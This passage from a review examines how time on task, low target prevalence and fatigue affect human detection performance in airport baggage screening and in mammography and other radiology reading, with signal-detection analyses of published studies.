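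The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, no patient's care depended on the answer and the radiologists knew they were being tested, so they may have looked longer or recommended further tests more freely. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. That is reasonable, but a working day and a test may differ in other ways too. The study also compared single clinical readings by a mix of 14 people with the average of six people's laboratory readings, although the result was similar when Evans and colleagues used only those six people's clinical readings. Removing cases that the same person had read twice did not change the pattern either.

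A cleaner comparison is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

The rates give d′ = 1.4 and c = 0.16 in the clinic, and d′ = 1.8 and c = −0.28 in the laboratory. The radiologists therefore used a stricter criterion in the clinic, as the meta-analysis would predict, but they also seem to have been less sensitive there. The lower sensitivity could come from low prevalence or the setting. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence causes perhaps half of the misses in cancer screening. This assumes that prevalence explains most of the difference between the clinic and the laboratory, so it is better treated as an upper estimate.

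### Remedies that make people search longer

Making people search longer has mostly not helped, although it should if they miss rare targets because they give up too early. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, list several failed attempts. In 2007, Wolfe's laboratory forced people to respond more slowly, without reducing their misses. Kunar and colleagues showed half of the items first and added the rest a second later, which did not help either. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at also failed to help.

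Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people saw the rare target but pressed "absent" out of habit. When they let people correct their last answer, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Other researchers have not replicated this result with harder searches, and Mitroff later reported the effect in a study with Biggs. Hasty key presses may explain the misses in simple displays, but they do not explain them in images that are hard to search.

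Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe a change of instructions that did eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But people then picked something in every image, including those without a target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

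Studies disagree on whether pairing searchers reduces misses. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, two people missed about as many targets as the better of the two did alone, because both tended to miss the same ones. Kunar and colleagues, however, found in 2021 that pairs missed fewer targets than individuals in a laboratory mammogram task. Giving each person a different type of target to look for reduced misses in a study by Menneer and colleagues.

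Employers could also select people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a set of short tests and a search task at 10% prevalence. Performance on the same search at 50% prevalence predicted performance at 10% well, with a correlation of 0.67. Students whose detection held up better during a 15-minute letter-watching test also did better, but that correlation was only 0.29. Students who did well at low prevalence took longer to answer "absent", and they did not find more targets simply by raising more false alarms.

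### Remedies that change what people expect

Bursts of common targets were the most successful remedy in Wolfe's 2007 experiments. In the procedure Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays at 2% prevalence without feedback, interspersed with ten blocks of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. Their miss rate was then no higher at 2% than at 50%, but they also made more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. The bursts added 40% to the work, and other experiments suggest that the benefit of a burst lasts for only a few dozen images. Later studies of cytologists and newly trained airport screeners found that bursts also raised d′, so the extra hits may not always come only from a lower criterion.

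In 2012, Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed a target in 20% of the images they had correctly passed. Both hits and false alarms went up. An employer who tried this would have to deceive the staff, probably for as long as the benefit was needed.

Rewarding people more for finding rare targets can reduce misses. Hadjipanayi and colleagues asked people to look for three targets that differed in prevalence. When the rare ones earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still had more influence than reward, but the points only earned entries in a £25 lottery, so larger rewards might have more effect. Earlier studies of rewards had conflicting results. A higher reward for hits also makes a lower criterion worthwhile, as the formula for c implies, so an employer should expect more false alarms.

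Chen and Howe wanted to improve on double screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In their alternative, only one person read each real image at first. Readers spent the time saved on catch trials, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the overall prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 catch trials for every 100 real images. The students who tested both methods knew what the extra images were for.

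With letters as targets, catch trials probably increased both hits and false alarms, and there was weak evidence that they improved sensitivity (d′). With fuzzy discs, which look more like tumours, hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20% and sensitivity did not improve. At that rate, a screening programme would recall about 200 healthy women for every 1,000 screened, to find some of the three or four with cancer. Chen and Howe had hoped to arrange a clinical trial but advised against one. Only seven pairs of students read the images in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a small gain in sensitivity.

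Becker and colleagues mixed single planted targets, which they call probes, in with the ordinary images. In their first experiment, people looked for a T among Ls in 250 real displays, 10% of which contained a T, and 50 probes. After each probe, a red circle marked the target. People found more of the real targets than without probes, and the benefit was about as large as from a single burst of 50 images. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the hit rate for real targets rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms did not change, but they were so rare throughout that a lower criterion could easily have gone undetected.

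The eye tracking provides better evidence that the criterion was not responsible. People still rejected about as many of the targets they looked at, and they inspected no more items before giving up. Their eyes went first to items that resembled the usual probe, so they failed to look at the target in 12.5% of cases rather than 17.8%. Probes without feedback also helped, apparently because they made targets seem more common.

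The benefit did not extend to targets unlike the probes. When people looked for both Ts and Os but every probe was a T, they found more Ts and no more Os. Wolfe's 2007 bursts helped people find guns and knives that had not appeared in the bursts, but probes probably need to share features with the real targets. Airports already project fictitious threats into images of real bags, and Becker and colleagues doubt that such images could cover everything a real threat might look like. The number of probes needed is another obstacle. Probes raised the prevalence from 10% to 25% in the first experiment, but raising it from 1% to 25% would take 32 probes for every 100 real items.

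## Airport baggage screening and the 20-minute rule

Airport screeners look for rare targets in a stream of X-ray images, and European law limits how long they may do this without a break. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, a person screening cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stay away from images for at least ten minutes. The limit applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. The same rule covers hold baggage and air cargo.

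Screeners usually spend the ten minutes on another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand or helping passengers prepare their belongings. The rule limits time on task, but because it doesn't require rest, it does little about fatigue from a long shift or too little sleep.

In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) suggests that the 20-minute limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research, where detection often declines within 15 to 20 minutes. This origin is plausible but undocumented, because her source is a 2019 conversation with an airport security expert. Few researchers had studied time on task in baggage screening when the Commission adopted the regulation.

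The 20-minute rule appears to be unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation. The Commission described the 2026 amendments as minor, and their apparent draft, *Annex to the Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2025), contains nothing about screening time.

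Airports would like longer sessions, partly because many are moving image review to quieter rooms away from the checkpoint. Screeners who rotate every 20 minutes then lose time walking to and from the room.

### Threat image projection

Much of the evidence from working airports comes from threat image projection, which inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images of real bags. The software selects between 1% and 4% of bags and adds a prerecorded X-ray of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item at a random position. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictitious. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

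The system records each planted threat as a hit or a miss. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate is below a set threshold must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results. The planted threats are also meant to make targets less rare and so reduce the low-prevalence effect.

Measuring one screener's hit rate takes many planted threats, because some are much harder to see than others. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, they recommend at least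 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. At this airport, where 2.9% of images contained a planted threat, a screener would need to inspect about 7,400 bags to see that many.

The average hit rate rose during the four years, and the best screeners became harder to tell apart because many were close to the maximum. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 threats. The screeners may have improved at the job or learned to recognise the planted pictures, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

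Some of the pictures also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues reported in 2022 that screeners at one airport considered about a third of them unrealistic. To check whether the scores still reflected real ability, Buser and colleagues compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners with better scores were more likely to find these items, but overall they found 79%, a lower rate than for planted threats. A screener who finds 90% of planted threats will therefore probably find fewer than 90% of real ones, so the scores are more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats are found.

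The most serious limitation of these systems for research on time on task is that they do not record false alarms. They count all the bags that a screener rejects, and many of those contain a real but harmless violation, such as a large bottle of water. Without a false alarm rate, researchers can't calculate sensitivity or the criterion. Another version of the technology inserts complete prerecorded bags, including harmless ones, and can measure both hit and false alarm rates.

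### Studies of screening time

In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues tested professional screeners in a laboratory over four one-hour blocks. According to Buser, the screeners' hit rate, false alarm rate and response times all declined after the first hour, but A′, a measure of sensitivity, did not. This suggests that they became more reluctant to report threats rather than worse at recognising them. Because the study compared whole hours, it does not show how performance changes after 20 minutes.

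Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used threat image projection data from an airport, covering sessions of up to 30 minutes. Overall, the hit rate did not change reliably with time on task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023) that the hit rate in busy sessions, with more than 5.4 images a minute, fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. In slower sessions it was stable.

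A fall from 94% to 87% means the miss rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when European screeners have to stop. But Buser's thesis gives the decline in the same study as only two percentage points, which matches the 20-minute figure and leaves out the later drop. The size of that drop matters for any proposal to extend sessions to 30 minutes, so it is worth confirming at another airport.

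Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the rule by asking 71 professional screeners to inspect simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took ten minutes off after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without a break. Everyone did the test twice, several weeks apart, once with threats in one of every eight images and once with threats in half. The researchers scored the first 24 images of every five-minute block, so all screeners' results came from the same images.

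Neither group's performance declined over the hour, and breaks did not affect it. Sensitivity, measured as d_a, rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. The group without breaks reported more distress, though individuals varied a lot.

After the first 20 minutes, the false alarm rate fell when one image in eight contained a threat and rose when half of them did. The researchers had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners apparently adjusted their criterion only after seeing the images themselves.

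This experiment is good evidence that an experienced screener can work for an hour without losing sensitivity. It is weaker evidence about screening at airports, where threats are much rarer, a miss can be catastrophic and screeners repeat the session day after day. In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues also found no difference between break schedules, but they tested novices.

### Four months at an airport

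Buser and colleagues therefore ran an 18-week field study at an international airport. The national aviation authorities allowed it on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk. The researchers randomly divided the screeners at one checkpoint into two groups and later analysed those who had completed at least eight sessions. The 22 people in the study group could screen for up to 60 minutes, but could stop earlier if they felt tired or lost concentration. The 19 people in the control group continued to rotate after about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a separate room near the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to decide on each image.

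The two groups inspected 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions. Sessions lasted 34.7 minutes on average in the study group and 20.8 in the control group. The analysis of hits used far less data, about 6,300 planted threats shown to the study group, or five or six per session.

Time on task had no reliable effect on the hit rate by itself, but it interacted with workload, the average number of images per minute since the session began. The article's odds ratios and graph show that the hit rate fell over time when workload was high, although its text mistakenly gives the interaction a positive sign. The table gives the hit rates that the published odds ratios imply for a typical screener around midday. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and low and high workload are one standard deviation below and above the average.

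| Workload | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

Buser and colleagues describe the hit rate as stable at average workload because its fall of about two points was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a very slight rise, so a modest decline remains quite possible.

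High workload affected only 15% of the images, so preventing it would have improved the airport's overall hit rate very little. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, workload, time of day and the date combined. An airport might therefore gain more from selecting and training screeners well than from adjusting their session length.

The average hit rate was almost the same in both groups, at 85.5% in the study group and 85.7% in the control group. This is reassuring, but with so few screeners the comparison could have missed a true difference of about four points. The averages also cover whole sessions, so a five-point drop after the 20-minute mark would lower the average for a 35-minute session by only about two points.

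"High workload" also means different things at different airports. The study group inspected roughly seven images a minute on average, which Meuter and Lacherez would have counted as a busy session. But the average decision took 3.6 seconds, so they spent less than half of each minute deciding about images. The gaps between bags may have acted as short breaks, like the 30-second pauses that reduced the decrement in Jenkins's experiment. If so, the results would not apply to someone working through a backlog without pauses.

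Screeners also had some control over their workload. The number of passengers largely determines how many images arrive, but when bags are waiting, a screener who decides faster sees more images per minute. In some of the busy sessions with falling hit rates, the screener may have been rushing.

### Stopping when tired

The screeners' freedom to stop is the study's greatest weakness as a test of longer sessions. If people stop when they notice they are losing concentration, the images inspected after 40 or 50 minutes come mostly from those who still felt alert. The hit rate late in a session will look better than it would if everyone had to continue. Buser and colleagues' analysis accounts for differences in skill between screeners, but not for the same screener stopping early on a bad day.

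It is unclear how often this happened. Screeners gave a reason for finishing early in 436 of the study group's 1,170 sessions. Fifteen screeners chose to stop in 129 of these, and something external ended the other 307. The remaining 734 sessions have no recorded reason. Sessions averaged 34.7 minutes, so these 734 can hardly all have lasted the full hour, and some screeners may have stopped because they were tired without writing it down.

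Buser and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore support a rule of "up to 60 minutes, stop when you need to" better than a fixed hour. Even the flexible rule depends on screeners noticing when they start to miss things. In the 129 sessions that screeners chose to end, they did not stop sooner when workload was high, although hits fell then. They worked slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screeners may find quiet sessions more tiresome, even if they miss more in busy ones.

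Choosing when to stop may still be good for the screeners themselves. The study group reported somewhat more engagement than the control group and no more distress or worry. The distress result differs from the laboratory finding. Buser and colleagues suggest that this choice may have helped, as may the break from the busy checkpoint. They also note that the study group may simply have been more aware of taking part in research.

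### Saving effort

During longer sessions, the screeners in the field study decided slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. The published figures imply that, at average workload, the share of rejected bags fell from about 11.7% early in a session to 11.0% late in it. Neither of the two main older theories explains this well. Someone running out of a mental resource should slow down and make more mistakes of both kinds, misses and false alarms. If boredom were the cause, the hit rate should have fallen most when few bags arrived.

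Rubinstein proposed another explanation in 2020, dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people save mental resources before these run out. As a session continues, they spend less effort on each image, decide faster and report fewer targets, without necessarily intending to. Hits, false alarms and response times should therefore decline together, and more steeply when workload is high, because there is more effort to save.

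Buser and colleagues consider their results consistent with this theory, and the fall in hits at high workload fits it. The rejection rate also fell slightly more at high workload. But according to the published coefficients, screeners sped up slightly less over the session at high workload than at low workload. Speeding up during the session therefore can't explain why hits fell only at high workload, although screeners were faster at high workload from the start.

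The laboratory experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that screeners were saving effort. If they were, they should have reported fewer threats as the hour went on, however often threats appeared. But when half the images contained a threat, they made more false alarms after the first 20 minutes, which suggests that they were learning how common threats were. The same learning could explain why false alarms fell when threats were rarer. Because airports usually can't measure false alarms, the field data can't show whether screeners lost sensitivity, became less willing to report a threat or searched less thoroughly.

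### The case for 30 or 40 minutes

Buser and colleagues propose that regulators consider allowing 30 to 40 minutes of continuous screening. Sessions in the study group lasted about 35 minutes on average. Of the 15 screeners who answered a survey afterwards, most found it hard to continue after 30 to 40 minutes, and their ideal session length averaged 32 minutes. Longer sessions would make staffing easier, and the faster decisions and fewer hand searches would move passengers through more quickly. The researchers recommend repeating the study in remote screening rooms at other airports before trying longer sessions at noisier checkpoints.

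Fewer hand searches are a benefit only if the screeners are clearing more harmless bags. The hit rate fell in busy periods, which suggests that they sometimes also cleared bags that contained a threat.

The survey and the average session length show what screeners prefer, not when they begin to miss more threats. The evidence on missed threats supports 30-minute sessions better than 40-minute ones, at least when the flow of bags is moderate, because more of the field data come from the first half hour and later results depend more on who chose to continue. In busy periods even 30 minutes is doubtful, since Meuter and Lacherez found a decline between 20 and 30 minutes.

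In her thesis, Buser prefers to let screeners choose when to stop, at any point between 20 minutes and a fixed maximum. This would suit the large differences between people, but it may not protect detection in busy periods if screeners don't stop earlier then.

The existing rule takes some account of workload because it applies only to an uninterrupted flow of images. Both airport studies found a decline in conditions close to this, so their results are weaker evidence against the rule than the overall averages suggest. However, the regulation does not define an uninterrupted flow. Limiting the number of images as well as the minutes would be more precise, but neither study tested such a limit, and the same workload seems to have had different effects at the two airports.

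## Radiologists over a batch of mammograms and a long shift

Breast cancer screening produces records of real cancers, so researchers can study how time on task affects detection in ordinary work without planting targets, as airports have to. Women whose mammograms (X-rays of the breast) look suspicious return for further tests, which show whether they have cancer. Cancer registries also record many of the cancers that appear after a clear result. These studies need very large numbers of mammograms because screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100.

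In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. If the two disagree, a third reader or a group decides. The mammograms come in batches, usually from one machine on one day, and both readers normally work through a batch in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers will be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms.

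### Reversing the order

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which the two readers took the batch in opposite orders, so that women at the end of one reader's batch would be at the start of the other's. The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres and included 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each of about 37,700 batches to be read forwards by both readers, backwards by both, or in opposite directions. Some pairs both read backwards so that a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch belonged to.

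When two readers went through a batch of mammograms in opposite orders rather than the same order, disagreements, recalls and detected cancers did not reliably increase. If attention faded during a batch, all three should have increased, because a fresh reader would sometimes have caught a cancer that a less attentive colleague had missed.

| | Same order | Opposite orders | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
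|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reading in opposite orders also made no difference among younger women, in the first and last five cases of each batch, or in later batches of the day. Only 16 of the centres had systems designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second, but the result was the same at those centres. About 13% of the women in the opposite-orders group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which would have diluted any benefit slightly.

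The trial is strong evidence against the remedy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had expected it to help detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which is just outside the confidence interval.

The trial is much weaker evidence that individual readers don't get worse over a batch. Suppose each reader's hit rate fell steadily from 90% to 60% over the batch, the two readers missed cancers independently, and arbitration never discarded a cancer that either had found. Together they would find 93.0% of cancers when reading in the same order and 94.5% when reading in opposite orders. With about 6,000 cancers among the 600,000 women in each group, opposite orders would find about 90 more. The trial's confidence interval runs from about 120 fewer to 240 more, so even this severe decline could have gone unnoticed.

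### Along a single batch

In a more direct test, which they had not planned in advance, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked at how the first reader's own decisions changed with position in the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). The recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers recalled fewer healthy women as the batch went on.

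The size of the fall in recalls is less certain. The odds of recall fell by almost 30% in the raw data, but by 17% in the fitted model, or 11% after adjusting for women's age and whether they had been screened before. The model assumes a steady decline, so it probably understates a steep drop at the start. Adjusting for previous screening matters because readers recall women far more often at their first screening, and these women may have been more common early in a batch or in short batches.

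A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes to read, long enough for most of the decline seen in laboratory experiments to appear. The results are therefore good evidence against a steep decline in the first half hour of this work, but they can't show what happens in the second hour. Position in the batch is an imperfect measure of time on task because readers often start another batch immediately, so the first woman in a new batch may be the 36th since the reader's last break.

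### Up to 200 women without a break

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, returned to the trial's data to study longer sessions. They joined consecutive batches and assumed that a reader had taken a break whenever 20 minutes passed without a decision. To the 8,761 cancers found by screening, they added 2,046 interval cancers, defined here as cancers diagnosed within three years of a clear screening result.

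The table gives the model's estimates for a single reader, including the detection rates from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' supplement.

| Women examined since the last break | Recall rate | Cancer detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.66% | 0.708% |
| 40 | 3.99% | 0.696% |
| 100 | 3.69% | 0.675% |
| 200 | 3.24% | 0.643% |

Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds by the 200th. Most readers took more than two hours to review 200 women's mammograms.

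Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved with time on task, and recommend letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates in the table amounts to 28,400 recalls a year. Breaks partly reversed the improvement. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, and 4.7% at the start of a session when shorter breaks also counted as starting a new session. Requiring frequent breaks would therefore probably send more healthy women for tests.

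The detection rate in the table falls by 9% between the second woman and the 200th, but the fall isn't statistically significant. The confidence interval for the trend runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%. The estimate also depends on what counts as a break. Detection rises slightly with a ten-minute threshold and falls by 4% with a 60-minute threshold. The data rule out a collapse in detection over 200 women, but not a modest decline.

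A stricter criterion should lower the hit rate modestly. The published figures imply that a single reader starts by finding roughly 70% of the cancers that were found at screening or in the next three years, with a false alarm rate of 4.0%. By the 200th woman, the false alarm rate is about 2.6%. If d′ stays the same and the bell curves are equally wide, a criterion strict enough to produce that change would also lower the hit rate to about 63%. That is a relative fall of about 10%, close to the model's estimate.

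Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the harm may be smaller, because English readers recall so many women that a slightly stricter criterion excludes mainly those with minimal signs of cancer. They also propose that the quitting threshold in Wolfe and Van Wert's model falls the longer readers work, which would explain the faster reading. Experienced readers may lose little by searching for less time, because they can often tell at a glance that something in an image is abnormal.

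In the trial, recalls and reading times fell over the course of a batch whether it was read in the original or reversed order, which helped to rule out the possibility that the women at the start differed from those at the end. Both also fell when the analysis included only sessions above a certain length, so the pattern doesn't arise simply because faster and stricter readers work longer. As in the airport study, though, readers could stop when they wanted, so the results may not apply to someone who has to continue.

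### A small loss in Norway

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian screening programme and found a decline in detection. They treated a 15-minute pause as the end of a batch. In the programme, two radiologists independently score each woman's mammograms from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more sends the case to a consensus meeting.

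The first two columns of figures below come from their model. The last two apply the formulas for d′ and c to those figures.

| Position in the batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancers from normal tissue hardly changed, even after they had read mammograms from 300 women. A stricter criterion for recall can explain almost all of the drop in cancers detected. The English and Norwegian results may therefore reflect the same shift, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe theirs as an improvement and Backmann and colleagues are more concerned about the missed cancers. Which description is better depends on how many unnecessary recalls are worth accepting to find one more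 cancer.

The Norwegian hit rates are too high in absolute terms because they exclude interval cancers and a miss counted only if the other radiologist had flagged the case. In about a quarter of the roughly 7,100 cancers that screening found, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammograms as normal. Without the second reading, screening would have missed many of these cancers.

Cancers were unusually common among the first three women in a batch, which is a more serious problem for the comparison over time. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or first readers sometimes told a colleague about suspicious cases, and the colleague then read those first. The researchers excluded those three positions, but if some obvious cancers had also moved to the positions just after them, the cancers left for later would have been harder to find. Part of the apparent decline might then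 come from the order of the cases.

Backmann and colleagues suggest that batches of about 60 to 70 mammograms may be suitable. Their own data don't show a limit there, since the hit rate declines smoothly before and after that range. The suggestion is based more on laboratory research and on a small study in which radiologists began to blink more after 20 three-dimensional breast scans, or about 23 minutes.

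Results for other kinds of image are mixed. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2015) re-analysed older experiments in which abnormalities were common. According to Backmann and colleagues, readers found fewer abnormalities and made fewer false alarms as they worked through 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest CT scans, but not through 27 to 50 mammograms. The decline in the bone set is hard to interpret because the 30 harder cases came last. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of short breast MRI scans, accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in a batch. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram, so reading 50 scans may be considerably more work than reading 50 women's mammograms.

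### After a day's reading

Even the longest of these sessions usually takes up only part of a working day. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) tested 40 radiologists before they had read any images that day and again after a day of clinical reading. Half were fully qualified and half were residents, doctors still training in the specialty. They all read the same 60 sets of bone X-rays both times, so differences between cases can't explain the result. Half of the sets showed a fracture, which ranged from moderate to very subtle according to HealthExec's report on the study.

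Krupinski and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with a fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The average AUC fell from 0.885 early in the day to 0.852 late.

A stricter criterion can't explain the decline, because AUC doesn't depend on how readily someone reports a fracture. Assuming bell curves of equal width, d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. The mammogram readers in Norway lost almost none of their sensitivity over a batch of 300 women, so a day's reading seems to have had a different effect from a long batch.

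The effect was small, though. Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that 40 readers and 60 cases had been just enough to detect it. HealthLeaders reports that reading times did not change, although her team had expected radiologists to compensate for fatigue by reading more slowly. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes a later eye-tracking study that used some of the same images. In that study, viewing times were longer late in the day and people took longer to look at the fractures.

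Krupinski's team also measured visual accommodation, the eye's ability to focus at different distances. Focusing errors were larger after the day's work, and radiologists reported more fatigue and eye strain. Poor focus could plausibly make a fine fracture line harder to see. But as Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) point out in *Fatigue in radiology*, Krupinski's team did not test whether the radiologists whose eyes had tired most also lost the most accuracy, so eye strain is still only a possible cause.

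Two follow-up studies gave less consistent results. In the first, 44 radiologists searched for small growths in chest CT scans before and after a working day. Accuracy fell from 79% to 75% among residents, but not among qualified radiologists. In the second, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures as accurately as 20 rested radiologists from earlier studies, with AUCs of 0.945 and 0.944. Experience may reduce the effect of fatigue, and tired radiologists may still see obvious injuries.

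Night work had a larger effect in a small experiment by Hanna and colleagues, which Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also describe. Twelve radiologists looked for abnormalities in bone X-rays on a normal day and again on the morning after an overnight shift. Their accuracy was 0.926 on the normal day and 0.806 after the overnight shift. The overnight condition combined long hours of work, lost sleep and testing at an unusual point in the body clock, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

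### Errors by hour of the shift

Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in real work. In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (2018), they analysed 2,922,377 examinations from 2015 at a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read images sent from hospitals elsewhere. Other radiologists then reviewed the images, and a committee confirmed major discrepancies (errors in the first reading) in 4,294 examinations, or 0.15%. More of these errors occurred late in shifts than early, with a peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift.

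Shifts with a major discrepancy were also busier and longer. They averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 across all shifts. The trade publication Health Imaging reports that they lasted 8.97 hours on average, compared with 7.98 for shifts without a discrepancy. The study's abstract instead gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift at which errors occurred. The trade report's version is more plausible, because otherwise nearly all the errors would have had to come at the very end of a shift.

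These comparisons look like evidence that heavy workloads cause errors, but a busy shift also contains more opportunities for error. If every examination carried the same risk, the average volume of shifts with an error would be

average volume + (standard deviation)² / average volume

With an average of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.2, this comes to about 121, slightly more than the 119 that Hanna and colleagues observed. The same calculation for shift length, treating shifts without errors as typical, gives about 8.8 hours, compared with the observed 8.97. So almost all of both differences would appear even if fatigue and workload had no effect on accuracy.

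The late peak is better evidence of fatigue, but only if radiologists weren't reading more examinations, or harder ones, in those hours. The practice also had an unusually large share of overnight and urgent examinations, so the final hours of a shift may have fallen in the early morning or involved a different mix of patients. Hanna and colleagues found no reliable effect of the number of consecutive days worked.

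A smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues avoids the problem of exposure by comparing error rates. It covered 8,062 preliminary reports by ten residents on 12-hour night shifts. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that about 2% of the reports from the last two hours contained a major discrepancy, compared with 1% earlier. According to Health Imaging, the rate had not changed reliably during the first ten hours. Only 79 reports contained such errors, about 23 of them from the last two hours, so the doubling is an imprecise estimate. The study also can't show whether the residents did worse because they had worked for ten hours or because it was five in the morning.

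### Time of day and reading volume

If night work itself impairs accuracy, error rates should be higher at night even when night shifts are no longer than day shifts. In large datasets, the difference is small. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. Patients who need these scans at night may be more seriously ill, which could explain some of the increase.

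*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports no reliable difference in errors between morning, evening and night. But the study had 99 errors among 1,006 X-rays, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

Time of day also affects mammogram readers, though not always in the same direction. Stinton and colleagues found that readers in the English trial were 7% more likely to recall a woman when they read her mammograms between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m., with no change in the cancer detection rate. Backmann and colleagues cite their own earlier study in Norway, where radiologists found a smaller share of cancers as the day went on but also made fewer false alarms, so they seem to have become stricter about recalling women. Local differences in who reads in the evening and which cases they read could explain why the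 results differ, although the English result held when the analysis left out readers who never worked evenings.

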